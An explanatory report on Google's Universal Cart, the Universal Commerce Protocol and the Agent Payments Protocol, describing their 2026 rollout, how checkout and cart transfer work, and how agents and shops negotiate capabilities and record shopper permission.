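# Google's Universal Cart and agentic checkout

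## What Google announced in May 2026 and what shoppers have received

Universal Cart is a shopping cart that Google keeps for a shopper across several of its services. It holds products from many shops at once, and the shopper can pay in the cart or transfer the items to a shop's own website. Google announced it on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. The same day, Google said it would extend the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common technical standard for placing orders with shops, to more countries and more kinds of purchase. It also said it would start adding the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for recording what a shopper has allowed AI software to buy, to its own products.

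People shop across Google's services more than a billion times a day, according to Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), and the cart draws on the Shopping Graph, Google's database of more than 60 billion product listings. *Google's Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, described the cart as a new interface over payment, protocol and AI work that Google had already begun. That seems right, since both protocols were public before May and the cart was the part an ordinary shopper would see.

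As of early December 2026, shoppers in the United States have the cart in Google Search and in the app for Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Shoppers in Canada have the checkout but not the cart. AP2 has reached Gemini in a more cautious form than Google described in May. Several other parts of the announcement still have no known launch.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person as well as answering questions. Software that puts a vacuum cleaner in a basket and pays for it is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only explains which model is quietest is not.

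Agentic commerce is shopping in which an AI agent does some of the finding, choosing or buying. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) describes an AI that helps find a product and, with the shopper's permission, also helps complete tasks such as placing the order.

The merchant of record is the business that is legally the seller and answers for the order. When someone buys a lip gloss from Ulta Beauty through Google's cart, the merchant of record is Ulta Beauty. Google promised in May that the brand would keep this role however the shopper pays, and repeated the promise at the October launch, when it called the role "seller of record".

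A protocol is a set of rules that computer systems follow to exchange messages, and an open protocol has rules that anyone can read and build on. For example, people can email each other from different companies' programs because the programs follow the same published rules. UCP and AP2 are open protocols for shopping. Quintet explained that without something like UCP, each store would need a custom connection to each agent for every step from discovery to support after the sale.

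### Three degrees of delegation

Companies use "agentic" to describe both a price alert and a purchase made while the shopper is asleep. The risks of the two are very different, so it helps to sort products by how much the shopper delegates.

At the lowest degree, the AI only makes suggestions, and the shopper decides what to buy and places the order. Google's example in May was someone building their first custom PC from parts sold by several retailers. The cart would flag incompatible parts and suggest alternatives. This degree also includes price alerts, promo codes and cart transfer, in which the shopper moves the items from Google's cart to the shop's website and pays there.

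In the middle, the AI prepares the purchase and the person approves it. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) retells an example that Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, gave in November 2026. Woodward wanted a USB-C charger. Gemini compared models, asked about wattage and color, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay, the company's payment service. Google designed Gemini to get the person's approval for each particular order before it clicks "Buy".

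At the highest degree of autonomy, the AI buys alone within limits the person set beforehand. Google's example is a limited run of tickets, which an agent would buy the moment they go on sale. The person approves a description of the purchase, such as a brand, a product and a maximum price, and the agent decides when an offer fits it. Nobody reviews that decision before the payment goes through, so a mistake would not be caught in time.

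Universal Cart is mostly at the lowest degree. Its Google Pay checkout barely reaches the middle degree. The shopper has already chosen the goods, and Google's software fills in the saved card and address and sends the order after a few taps. AP2, as Google presented it in May, was at the highest degree. The shopper would name brands, products and a budget, and the agent would buy only when an offer met those criteria.

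UCP is the channel through which an order travels, so it has no degree of its own. The AP2 project distinguishes the protocols in much the same way in its advice to shops. It recommends UCP for shops that want shoppers to check out inside Gemini or AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and adding the AP2 extension if they plan for agents to buy "in the user's absence".

### From AP2 to the May announcement

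Google introduced its payment standard, AP2, before Universal Cart, on 16 September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that AP2 was meant to standardize how AI agents authorize and complete purchases, and to give banks and merchants a clean audit trail. More than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard, backed it at the start, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026). Eight months later, however, Google was still saying that AP2 would come to its own products in the future.

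In late 2025 Google released a checkout that could buy an item for the shopper, and it has kept the same design since. According to Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, the shopper tells Google which item to track, including the size, the color and the amount to spend. Google sends a notification when the price falls within that budget. If the shop is eligible, Google then offers to buy the item on the shop's website with Google Pay. The first eligible shops were in the US and included Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some stores that run on Shopify's software.

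The preset price determined when Google would ask about a purchase, but the shopper still chose whether to buy. Google undertook to ask permission every time and to buy "only after you've confirmed the purchase and shipping details".

UCP followed in January 2026 as an open standard that Google developed with retailers. Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that maintains open standards. Version 0.2 of AP2 came with the transfer. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says this version added "Human Not Present" payments, which are purchases an agent makes on its own, using instructions the user authorized earlier. The rules for the highest degree of delegation were therefore written before most shoppers had a product that could use them.

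At I/O, Google said the cart would reach US users of Search and the Gemini app "this summer", with YouTube and Gmail to follow. UCP checkout would expand to Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and to the UK later. It would also expand to YouTube in the US and to new kinds of purchase, starting "soon" with hotel bookings and local food delivery. AP2 would also arrive in the coming months, first in Gemini Spark, which heise's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) described as a new personal agent meant to carry out tasks independently in the background.

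### What has arrived

| Announced on 19 May 2026 | Date Google gave in May | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Cart in Search and the Gemini app, US | Summer 2026 | Available since 15 October |
| Universal Cart in YouTube and Gmail | After Search and Gemini, no date | No date in the October launch post; no launch found |
| UCP checkout in Canada | Coming months | Available since 4 November in AI Mode and the Gemini app, without the cart |
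| UCP checkout in Australia | Coming months | No launch found |
| UCP checkout in the UK | Later than Canada and Australia | No launch found |
| UCP checkout on YouTube, US | No clear date | No launch found |
| UCP for hotel booking and local food delivery | Soon | No launch found |
| AP2 in Google products, starting with Gemini Spark | Coming months | In Gemini since 17 November, after Spark became "Tasks"; Gemini asks before buying |

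The cart launched in the US on 15 October, missing its planned summer release by about three weeks. In mid-September, Southern (2026), in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*, reported that Google was still rolling out cart transfer and checkout testing to help shops prepare. Both were being added to Merchant Center, the tool shops use to manage their listings on Google. Suresh Ganapathy, a senior director for consumer shopping at Google, announced the launch in *An intelligent new shopping cart* (2026), which presented the cart as a help with holiday shopping. The large retailers that Google had named in May, such as Nike, Target and Walmart, were all on the October list.

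Google's October launch post also left out other parts of the May description. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, compared the two texts and found that the October one omitted YouTube and Gmail without saying whether Google had delayed or dropped those versions. The check for incompatible PC parts was missing too. An omission from a short launch post is weak evidence that a feature does not exist, and Google may have chosen to talk about price drops before the holidays. But EconoTimes' *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (2026) also found no schedule for YouTube or Gmail.

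On 4 November, Google launched what it calls "direct checkout" in Canada, which lets shoppers who find a product in AI Mode or the Gemini app buy it there with Google Pay. It runs on UCP, and the first stores were Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some Shopify merchants. The launch did not include the shared cart that holds goods from many shops. Google told Canadian retailers that it would add functions such as loyalty rewards over the following months, and that from 2027 a simpler way to connect through Merchant Center would let more of them turn on the checkout.

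Australia was due to launch in the same period as Canada, and the UK after both. The table has "no launch found" for them, as it does for hotels and food delivery, though a small trial could have begun without much notice. Google's list of countries does not include the European Union.

AP2 is the hardest row to score. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) explains that Gemini Spark started in May and became Tasks in October. At first only paying subscribers could use it. On 17 November Google opened it to free users in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, and added purchases through AP2, as *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced. The agent pays with digital tokens that stand in for the shopper's card number, under arrangements with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is a little unclear where these payments work. *Gemini's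 $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) counts them among the features that start in the US, but notes that Google's post names no country for them. Free access to Tasks in Australia is separate from the UCP checkout that Google promised there.

Google kept to its schedule, bringing AP2 to Spark's successor six months after the announcement. In May, Google had described an agent that buys when an offer meets the shopper's criteria. In November, shoppers could set a hard spending cap in advance, which is one of the limits such an agent would need, but Gemini would still pause for confirmation before clicking "Buy". Newsroom America mentioned adjustable task settings, but none that turns off the confirmation. Unless such a setting exists, Tasks belongs in the middle degree of delegation, alongside the checkout of late 2025, and no Google product available to shoppers today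 is known to buy entirely on its own.

Tasks does not yet combine the two protocols either. Google said in November that it would integrate UCP into Gemini next. This presumably refers to Tasks, because the cart in the Gemini app already checks out through UCP. For now, Tasks signs into ordinary websites with the user's stored passwords. A US shopper with the Gemini app has two ways to buy in it. The cart sends orders over a channel that the shop has agreed to and set up, while Tasks uses the shop's website much as a person would. Rijo reported that Google admitted the agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

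Google has also begun to give shoppers a place to check what the agent has bought. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) described a new page in Google Wallet, the company's app for cards and passes, that lists purchases made through Gemini. As of 19 November, the page was rolling out gradually on the web and on iPhones but had not yet come to the Wallet app on Android.

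## How Universal Cart takes an item from search to order

Suppose a shopper in the United States wants hiking boots, a kettle and a desk lamp, and the best offer for each is at a different shop. The shopper finds the boots in Google Search and the other two while chatting with Gemini, and adds all three to Universal Cart. Google stores the items itself and contacts a shop only when the shopper chooses to move items to that shop, according to Google's *购物车 API 实现*, the Chinese edition of its technical guide to cart transfer. No shop holds stock for the shopper in the meantime, so someone else can buy the last pair of boots in the right size.

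### Tracking, alerts and suggestions

Google's software then monitors the items in the background. In May, Google promised information on deals, price drops, and price history, and an alert when an out-of-stock item returns (PPC Land, 2026). Price history would help the shopper judge whether $100 is cheap for those boots or just their usual price. Constantin listed alerts for price drops and restocks in the October version, but not price history.

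The alerts depend on how fresh Google's product data is. PPC Land reported that in November 2025 the Shopping Graph held more than 50 billion listings and updated 2 billion of them, or about 4%, every hour. Google presumably refreshes popular products most often, but a price in the cart can still lag behind the shop's. The buyer pays the price the shop returns at checkout.

Reports differ on how the cart handles promo codes. Constantin wrote that it "surfaces" them, which could mean that it only shows them. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that it adds available codes automatically. Schwartz also quoted Google as saying that the cart helps people "stay on top of promos", which could mean either. Shoppers who expect a discount can check the total before paying.

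The cart also suggests which card to use. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs ads and commerce at Google, said the suggestions draw on the card perks, loyalty memberships and shop offers in Google Wallet, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. If one of the shopper's cards gives 5% back on shoes, the cart could recommend it for the boots. It would not suggest a better card that the shopper has never saved in Wallet.

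### Paying inside Google

Each shop decides whether to let shoppers pay inside Google, transfer their carts to its own site, or both. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google mock-up of a cart for a made-up retailer called Everloom. The cart has a "Buy now" button above a button for checking out on Everloom's site.

Native checkout is Google's name for paying inside its own services. The shopper needs a delivery address and a payment method saved in their Google Account. When they press the checkout button, Google sends the shop the product numbers and quantities, along with a city, state and ZIP code. The shop replies with prices, estimated tax and delivery options. Google Pay fills in the card and address, and the shopper reviews the order and presses "Pay with GPay". The shop receives the order and Google shows a thank-you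 page.

An AI agent takes no part in the payment, although Google presents the cart as agentic commerce. The agent may help fill the basket, but according to *Native checkout*, Google's developer guide for this route, it hands over to an ordinary Google form before the shopper deals with delivery and payment details. Google uses a form because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. An AI model might misread a quantity or choose an old address, while a form passes on whatever the shopper confirmed.

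Google's guide gives an example order of $100 running shoes and a $25 T-shirt from one shop. The shop adds $5.49 in fees and $10.50 in estimated tax, with no shipping charge yet, for a total of $140.99. When the shopper changes the address from Sunnyvale to Mountain View, the shop adds $6.00 for ground shipping and raises the tax to $11.20, which brings the total to $147.69. Google made up these figures, but a real total could also rise during checkout.

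Google has a much smaller role after the order is placed. The shop sends the confirmation email, and the shopper must contact the shop to cancel, return an item or report a fault, according to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*. Google keeps a "My orders" page with the delivery status, total and payment method, but deleting an order from that page does not cancel it. Google also does not hold the money. According to its *Pay on an app or website*, the transaction is between the shop and the card issuer, so a shopper seeking a refund has to deal with them.

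### Transferring the cart to the shop

When the shopper presses a button to transfer a cart, Google sends the shop one request listing everything the shopper has chosen from that shop. The shop replies with a link to a cart on its own site containing those items. The link can expire, so it may not work if the shopper returns to it days later.

In Google's example of two red T-shirts at $25 each, the shop returns an estimated total of $50 and notes that it will calculate taxes at checkout. The shopper then checks out like any other visitor to the site, with whatever payment methods and member discounts the shop offers. The shop sends the confirmation and handles support and returns, as it does with native checkout.

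*Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) calls the transfer from Google's cart to the shop's site a "one-way handoff". If a shopper has two T-shirts in the cart and removes one on the shop's site, Google's cart will probably still show two. Google's *Cart API* promotes sending shoppers to the shop's site as a chance for shops to sell them more expensive or additional products, which is harder to do on a Google payment screen.

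### One payment or three

Google's technical pages suggest that each shop gets a separate order, although Schwartz wrote that people can add products from several merchants and check out in a single cart, which sounds like one payment for everything. A native checkout session runs on one shop's server, which returns one merchant name, one set of terms and one total. *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) introduced the protocol's cart function as a way to add several items from a single store.

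A developer building a storefront for several independent Shopify brands ran into the same limit. In *Multi-merchant cart/checkout in UCP*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the developer reported finding no documented way to pay several shops in one session and asked whether to run separate checkouts and combine them. The limit is also consistent with Google's payment arrangements. A marketplace can take one payment and divide it among its sellers, but Google can't do this because it does not hold or process the shopper's money.

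A cart with goods from three shops therefore almost certainly produces three orders and three card charges, though Google does not state this outright. One button could still place all three orders, but Google's mock-up shows a "Buy now" button for a single retailer, and its checkout guide does not describe a button that covers several.

The table shows how this works for the boots, kettle and lamp. The prices are invented, and the 8% sales tax applies to the goods only. The boot shop has a 20% promo code, and the kettle and lamp shops deliver free on orders over $50.

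| Shop | Goods | Promo code | Shipping | Tax | Card charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot shop | $100.00 | −$20.00 | $6.00 | $6.40 | $92.40 |
| Kettle shop | $25.00 | none | $5.00 | $2.00 | $32.00 |
| Lamp shop | $60.00 | none | free | $4.80 | $64.80 |
| All three | $185.00 | −$20.00 | $11.00 | $13.20 | $189.20 |

The shopper's card statement would show three separate charges of $92.40, $32.00 and $64.80 rather than one charge of $189.20. The promo code lowers only the price of the boots. The kettle costs $5 to ship even though the cart holds $185 of goods, because the kettle shop receives an order for only $25. One order can fail while the others go through, so if the kettle has sold out, the boots and lamp still arrive. If the lamp is the wrong color, the shopper returns it under the lamp shop's rules.

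### The custom PC

Separate orders are a small nuisance for a kettle and a lamp, but they matter more for Google's example of the custom PC. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* describes the demo, in which the cart could warn that a processor does not work with the chosen motherboard (the main circuit board).

To catch a mismatched processor and motherboard, the software needs the exact model of both parts and the socket each one uses. A processor made for AMD's AM5 socket, for example, will not fit a board with the older AM4 socket. The check is simple if the specifications are right, but a shop's listing may omit the socket or cover several versions of a board under one title. The software would then have to find the answer elsewhere or guess.

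Other checks need more data. The memory must be the type the board accepts, the power supply must provide enough power for the whole machine, and the graphics card must fit inside the case. A newer processor may fit the socket but not start until the owner updates the board's firmware, its built-in software. The need for an update can depend on the individual board's manufacturing date, which a product listing is unlikely to include. The cart also has no record of parts the shopper already owns, unless the shopper mentions them.

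It is unclear whether Google compares the parts against a table of specifications or uses Gemini to assess compatibility. A table would be more reliable for sockets and memory. A language model could help extract specifications from messy listings and explain an incompatibility to a beginner. With either method, the software may lack the data to detect a problem, so the absence of a warning does not prove that the parts fit.

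A missed compatibility warning could leave the shopper with a processor from one shop that doesn't fit a motherboard from another, even though neither seller sent the wrong item. Returning either part would depend on that shop's policy, and the shop might charge a fee for an opened box. A shopper could also buy the motherboard and then find that the only processor that fits has sold out. Google's October launch post doesn't mention the compatibility check, so shoppers may not have it yet.

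### Hands-on tests and known faults

No hands-on test of the cart is known as of early December 2026, although some may exist. Constantin and Schwartz relied on Google's description in their launch-day articles, and the phone screens pictured with Constantin's article were simulated. Nobody appears to have measured how often the alerts arrive in time, whether the promo codes work, or whether the suggested card is the best one.

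According to Google's help page for Gemini, a purchase can fail because the item is out of stock, the bank has declined the card or the shopper has left out a required detail. The message "Something went wrong" can appear even when the order succeeded. Google tells shoppers to check "My orders" and then wait for an email from the shop, which may take some time. A shopper who tries again too soon could order the same item twice.

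Google's targets for shops also allow for a fair amount of failure. A shop's server should be available at least 95% of the time for each of the three requests that create, update and complete a native checkout. If a shop only just met that target and the failures were independent of each other, all three requests would succeed about 86% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, and large retailers probably do much better than the minimum, so this figure is a guide to what Google tolerates, not an estimate of what shoppers experience.

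### What a shop must do to take part

Shops need Google's approval to offer the checkout. According to Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center*, a shop first builds the technical connection, then fills in an interest form and waits for Google to select it. In the spring, Google's *UCP Integration Interest Form* limited the program to shops that fulfill orders from within the US and have a US bank account. Salesforce's *Enabling Google as a Platform* warns shops using Salesforce's software that publishing a profile and a product feed will not by itself produce a Buy button, because Google controls access. Rijo found no figure from Google for how many shops it has let in.

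Selected shops get a settings area in Merchant Center, which includes the testing tools that Southern reported in September. A shop's developers can use these tools to send test requests to their own server and read the replies before any customer is involved. For cart transfer, they test whether the server creates a cart properly. For native checkout, they create an order, change details such as the address and complete the purchase.

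Cart transfer is much easier to set up than native checkout. According to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*, shops that choose only cart transfer can skip the full product feed setup, the product warnings and the customer support information. These shops still take payment on their own sites, which probably explains the lighter requirements. A shop that wants native checkout must also send Google order updates, agree to extra program terms and pass a test of the Google Pay button. It must add the "native_commerce" attribute to each eligible product in its feed. Google says the Buy button will not appear without it. Google's support team reviews the connection before it goes live.

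The settings area still lists account linking as "coming soon", but Google's help page for shoppers already describes linking a store membership to a Google Account to collect points and get member prices at participating shops. Most likely, some early partners set up linking directly with Google, and smaller shops will have to wait.

A shop can leave by removing the add-on in Merchant Center. Google warns that the shop will then be unable to show or sell products in Google's agentic shopping services.

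## How the Universal Commerce Protocol connects agents and shops

Merchant Center is Google's own entry point for shops, but the technical connection a shop builds for it follows UCP, which other companies' agents can also use. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presented UCP at its launch as a common language for sellers, payment companies and the places where people shop.

The main argument for a shared protocol is that developers have fewer connections to build. If 10 agents each needed a custom connection to 1,000 shops, developers would have to build 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, they would build one for each agent and one for each shop, or 1,010 in all. The real saving is smaller because most of UCP is optional. An agent and a shop may support different parts of it, so they have to establish which parts they share before they can do business.

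### The four roles

UCP's documentation defines four roles:

- The platform is the software that uses what a shop offers. It can be an AI agent, a search engine or a company's purchasing system.
- The business sells the goods and is normally the merchant of record.
- The credential provider keeps the shopper's cards and addresses and issues payment tokens. Google Wallet and Apple Pay are examples.
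- The payment service provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, charges the card on the business's behalf.

One company can have several roles. When someone buys a lip gloss from Ulta Beauty and pays inside Google, Google is both the platform and, through Google Pay, the credential provider. Ulta Beauty is the business, and the payment service provider is whichever processor Ulta Beauty uses. In the examples below, the platform is an AI agent.

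### The shop's profile

Every shop that uses UCP publishes a profile, a small file for software to read, at the address "/.well-known/ucp" on its website. The profile lists the shop's capabilities, which are the functions it supports, such as checkout or order tracking. It also lists the UCP versions it supports, the ways to connect to the shop and the kinds of payment the shop accepts.

Some entries are extensions, which add options to a capability. For example, the discount extension adds promo codes, and the fulfillment extension adds delivery options. An extension can't be used without the capability it extends, called its parent.

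The agent also has a profile and must include the profile's address in every request, so a shop can look up what the agent supports even if the two have never dealt with each other.

### How an agent and a shop agree on functions

The agent first picks a UCP release. Each release is named by its date, and a shop can support older releases alongside its current one. According to the UCP specification, the agent should prefer the most recent release that it and the shop both support. The dates must match exactly, so if the agent supports only the January release and the shop supports only the April and August ones, the shop must return an error.

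The shop then compares the two profiles for that release:

1. It keeps the capabilities that appear by name in both profiles.
2. For each one, it chooses the latest version that both sides support, and drops the capability if they have no version in common.
3. It drops any extension that has no parent left on the list, and repeats this step until nothing more drops out.

UCP's own capabilities all carry the date of their release, so the second step rarely involves a choice. That step matters more for extensions that other companies write, such as a loyalty program, because those companies can support several versions at once.

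Suppose a shop supports the 2026-08-25 and 2026-04-08 releases, while an agent supports only 2026-04-08, so they use the April release. The shop lets agents search its catalog and check out, but it has no cart capability. The agent can search and fill carts, but it has no checkout capability because it sends people to the shop's website to pay. Both support discounts.

| Capability | Shop, 2026-04-08 | Agent, 2026-04-08 | Result |
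| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalog search | Yes | Yes | Active |
| Checkout | Yes | No | Dropped at step 1 |
| Cart | No | Yes | Dropped at step 1 |
| Discount | Yes | Yes | Dropped at step 3 |

The discount extension passes the first two steps because both profiles list it with the same date. In the April release of UCP (2026), it has two parents, checkout and cart, and needs only one of them to stay. Both have been removed, so the shop also drops the discount extension, which would have had no cart or checkout to apply a promo code to.

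This agent can search the shop's products but cannot buy them. If it tries to create a cart, the shop must return an error, which can include a link to a page where the person can continue. If the agent's developers later add checkout, checkout and discounts will work without any change by the shop. A shop and an agent can therefore both truthfully claim to support UCP and still be unable to complete a sale.

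### A suitcase from search to refund

UCP's documentation includes sample messages in which a fictional customer, Elisa Beckett, buys a Monos Carry-On Pro suitcase for $265.50. The samples start at checkout, but an agent would normally search the catalog first and then look up the suitcase by its product number. The agent could also put the suitcase in a cart, a UCP feature for people who have not yet decided to buy.

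When Beckett decides, the agent asks the shop to open a checkout session, a record on the shop's server of one purchase in progress. The shop gives the price as 26550, in cents. UCP uses whole numbers for money because computers can make small rounding errors with decimal fractions.

The session's status is "incomplete" while anything is missing, such as Beckett's address. The agent sends the missing details and the shop updates the session. In the sample, the shop offers free shipping to Mountain View, California. Once the shop has everything it needs, it changes the status to "ready_for_complete". Only the shop can set the status, so an agent cannot declare a purchase ready. A session lasts six hours unless the shop sets another limit, according to UCP's *Schema Reference*.

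The shop has also listed its payment handlers, each a published set of instructions for one way of paying, such as Google Pay. The agent follows the instructions, gets a token from the credential provider and sends it to the shop. The shop's payment service provider then uses the token to charge $265.50. The agent should never touch the card number, and the shop must not send payment credentials back to the agent.

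After the shop accepts the order, the status becomes "complete_in_progress". The agent must not change the order or start a second attempt to complete it, although it can repeat its request if the shop's reply got lost. This should reduce the risk of duplicate orders. The status then changes to "completed", and the shop supplies an order number. A session that expires or becomes invalid ends as "canceled".

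From then on, the shop sends updates to an address in the agent's profile without being asked. It must sign these messages digitally so that nobody else can fake a delivery notice. For Beckett's order, the shop first estimates delivery in two to three business days, then reports a delivery to the front door on 11 January 2026, with a tracking number. The next day it records a refund of $265.50 for a defective item. The message only reports the refund, and the shop returns the money through its payment provider.

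### When the purchase goes back to the person

The suitcase order needed Beckett's confirmation. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to finalize a checkout through a trusted interface unless both sides support the AP2 extension, which adds signed proof of the shopper's permission. Without AP2, an agent can prepare the whole order, but the shopper has to confirm it. Google's native checkout works this way, with its payment form and "Pay with GPay" button.

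Sometimes the person has to do more than confirm. If the shop needs something that the agent can't supply, the shop sets the status to "requires_escalation" and provides a link to a web page where the person continues. Shopify tells developers to send the person to the shop's own storefront in this case. The diagram in UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026) shows that this hand-off was already part of the checkout in January.

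The specification gives an example of an order with three problems. The phone number has the wrong format, the buyer has to choose a delivery window, and the order is over $500, so the shop wants the buyer to review it. The agent should correct the phone number first, then send the buyer to the shop for the other two. The $500 limit is only an example of a rule that a shop might set. If the suitcase shop had the same limit, Beckett's order would be well below it.

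A bank can also interrupt the purchase. Under 3-D Secure, a common security check for online card payments, the bank may ask the cardholder to prove their identity before it approves the charge. The shop then returns a link to the bank's check, and the agent must open it for the user and retry the purchase afterward. This could stop an agent from buying concert tickets while its user is asleep.

Some warnings can also send the shopper to the shop's website. A shop can require the agent to show a notice next to an item, for example that a food contains an allergen or that an engraved item cannot be returned. The agent must not hide the notice or let the shopper dismiss it. If the agent's app cannot display the notice properly, as might happen with a voice assistant, the agent must hand the purchase over to the shop.

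An agent can claim that its user qualifies for a group discount. If it says the user is a student, for example, the shop can provisionally take 10% off. But the shop must not complete the sale until it has verified the claim or the agent has withdrawn it. UCP lets the shop decide what counts as proof.

These rules all protect the shopper or the shop, but each also makes the agent less useful. If a shop hands over most of its orders, its customers get little more than a link to a prefilled checkout page. There appear to be no public figures on how often this happens.

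### Four ways to connect

A transport is a method of sending messages between the agent and the shop. UCP supports four, and each shop's profile lists the ones it offers.

- REST is the ordinary way for programs to exchange data over the web. The agent's software sends a request to an address on the shop's server and gets structured data back.
- MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. With MCP, "create a checkout" is a tool that the model can call.
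- A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, is for communication between AI agents. The shop runs an agent of its own, and the shopper's agent deals with that.
- Embedded checkout shows the shop's own checkout page inside the agent's app.

Embedded checkout is useful for purchases that are too complicated for the agent to handle. Shopify explains that the app opens the link from the checkout session in a window and receives messages as the buyer moves through the page. The app can handle some steps itself, such as choosing an address or a card. The buyer gets the shop's full checkout without leaving the app.

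### What a domain name proves

UCP relies on the ownership of web domains instead of a central register of participants or capabilities. Each capability's name begins with a domain written backward, so "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout" belongs to whoever controls ucp.dev. Shopify controls shopify.dev and can therefore create capabilities whose names begin with "dev.shopify" without asking anyone.

Before an agent uses a capability, it must check that the capability's definition file comes from the matching domain. For example, the agent must ignore a definition of UCP's checkout hosted on evil.example. The check also rejects addresses that merely contain the right domain somewhere in the text.

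Digital signatures do a similar job for messages. The sender signs a message with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature using the public key in the sender's profile. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone who holds the matching private key and that nobody has altered the signed parts. Shops must sign their order updates. For requests from agents, the specification only recommends that shops check who is asking, and it allows older methods, such as a secret key the two companies agreed on in advance.

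Neither check shows that a participant is honest. According to the specification, the domain check "guarantees provenance, not trust". A scammer could register a domain that looks like a famous luggage brand's, publish a correct profile and sign every message properly. The agent could confirm which domain it was dealing with, but it would need other evidence, such as reviews or a list of approved shops, to assess whether a suitcase would arrive.

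Shops also have to decide which agents to accept. Under UCP, any agent with a profile can in principle approach any shop without registering first, an arrangement called "permissionless onboarding". But the shop can refuse, and the specification advises shops to keep a list of platforms they have already approved. Platforms can also choose which shops they work with, as Google does for its cart.

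### What changed during 2026

The protocol has had four releases, dated 11 January, 23 January, 8 April and 25 August, according to UCP's *Announcements* (2026). In September, Handa (2026) showed the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body for the web, how the protocol had grown. The January release covered checkout, payment and orders. The April release added the catalog and the cart, which Gupta had announced in March as optional capabilities, and identity linking, which lets a shopper connect a store account to an agent without giving the agent the password. An agent that used only the January release therefore had to find products by other means, such as Google's Shopping Graph.

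The August release was mainly about groceries and payments. As Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reported, agents can now find physical stores, read their opening hours and order food by weight. Shops rarely cut the exact weight a customer orders, so if someone orders 2.00 lb of cheese and receives 1.90 lb, the shop records an adjustment to both the quantity and the price. The release also supports deposits, installments and splitting one order across several payment methods.

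The August release also included changes that do not work with older software, such as a new structure for delivery options. Shops that use the affected parts must update them before moving to the new release, but they can keep supporting an older release in the meantime.

A recent date in a shop's profile does not necessarily mean that the shop can do anything new. Shopify announced that its storefronts support the August release, but said that their set of capabilities had not changed. A release can also change while its date stays the same. UCP's *Versioning* explains that the date marks the last changes incompatible with earlier versions. Maintainers can add compatible improvements later, so two companies may have slightly different copies of the same release. This should rarely cause trouble, since the older copy normally lacks only a few additions.

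Hotels and restaurants are further behind. In July, a group of companies formed to write the rules for food, and in August another formed for lodging. The lodging group includes Booking.com, Expedia, Google, Hilton and Marriott. Its first draft of a booking capability was added to UCP's working draft on 25 September. The booking draft covers live prices and availability, guest registration and payment schedules. UCP's working draft also has a standard way to state a hotel's cancellation terms, which matter more for a room than for most goods.

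UCP does not allow businesses to list draft versions in their public profiles. A hotel and a platform can test the booking capability privately, but an agent can't discover it in the normal way until it appears in a dated release. This may partly explain why Google's promised hotel booking has no known launch yet. Food seems to be at an even earlier stage. DoorDash, Uber Eats and others are in the group, but UCP has announced no draft for food.

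### What UCP leaves open

UCP has no rule for how an agent should rank products. The protocol covers how the agent asks a shop about suitcases and how it orders one, but the agent's developer decides which shops to ask and which suitcase to rank first. An agent could rank by price, rank by reviews, or favor shops that advertise with its owner, and still follow the specification.

The shop also has limited influence over how an agent presents its checkout. It can suggest an order for its payment methods, perhaps because one has lower fees or less fraud, but the agent may use a different order. Loyalty benefits and recommendations for additional products are on UCP's list of future work, so for now shops and platforms have to arrange these through their own extensions.

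UCP also does not specify who gets credit for a sale. An agent can pass on the same kind of tracking codes that advertisers put in web links, and each shop interprets them as it likes. UCP sets no date by which shops must stop supporting an old release. A shop can drop one whenever it chooses, and any agent that has not been updated can then no longer buy there.

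## How the Agent Payments Protocol records a shopper's permission

Under UCP, an agent can complete a checkout without the shopper's final confirmation only if the agent and the shop both support AP2. Card payment normally relies on a person having pressed the button, but in these purchases software places the order. According to the introduction to AP2, current payment systems cannot establish whether the shopper gave the agent authority to make such a purchase, whether the order matches what the shopper wanted, or who is accountable if it goes wrong.

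AP2 mainly answers the first question. It gives the shop and the payment companies a signed record of what the shopper allowed, which they check before any money moves. The record is also useful evidence on the third question. The second question is harder to answer, because a genuine record can still contain the agent's misunderstanding.

The protocol uses digital signatures and hashes. The signatures, like those that protect UCP's messages, show who signed something and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different string.

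### The five roles

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and places the order.
- The merchant, or shop, provides the checkout and verifies that the agent may buy these items.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment method and verifies that the agent may use it.
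- The merchant payment processor takes the payment and verifies that it belongs to this order.
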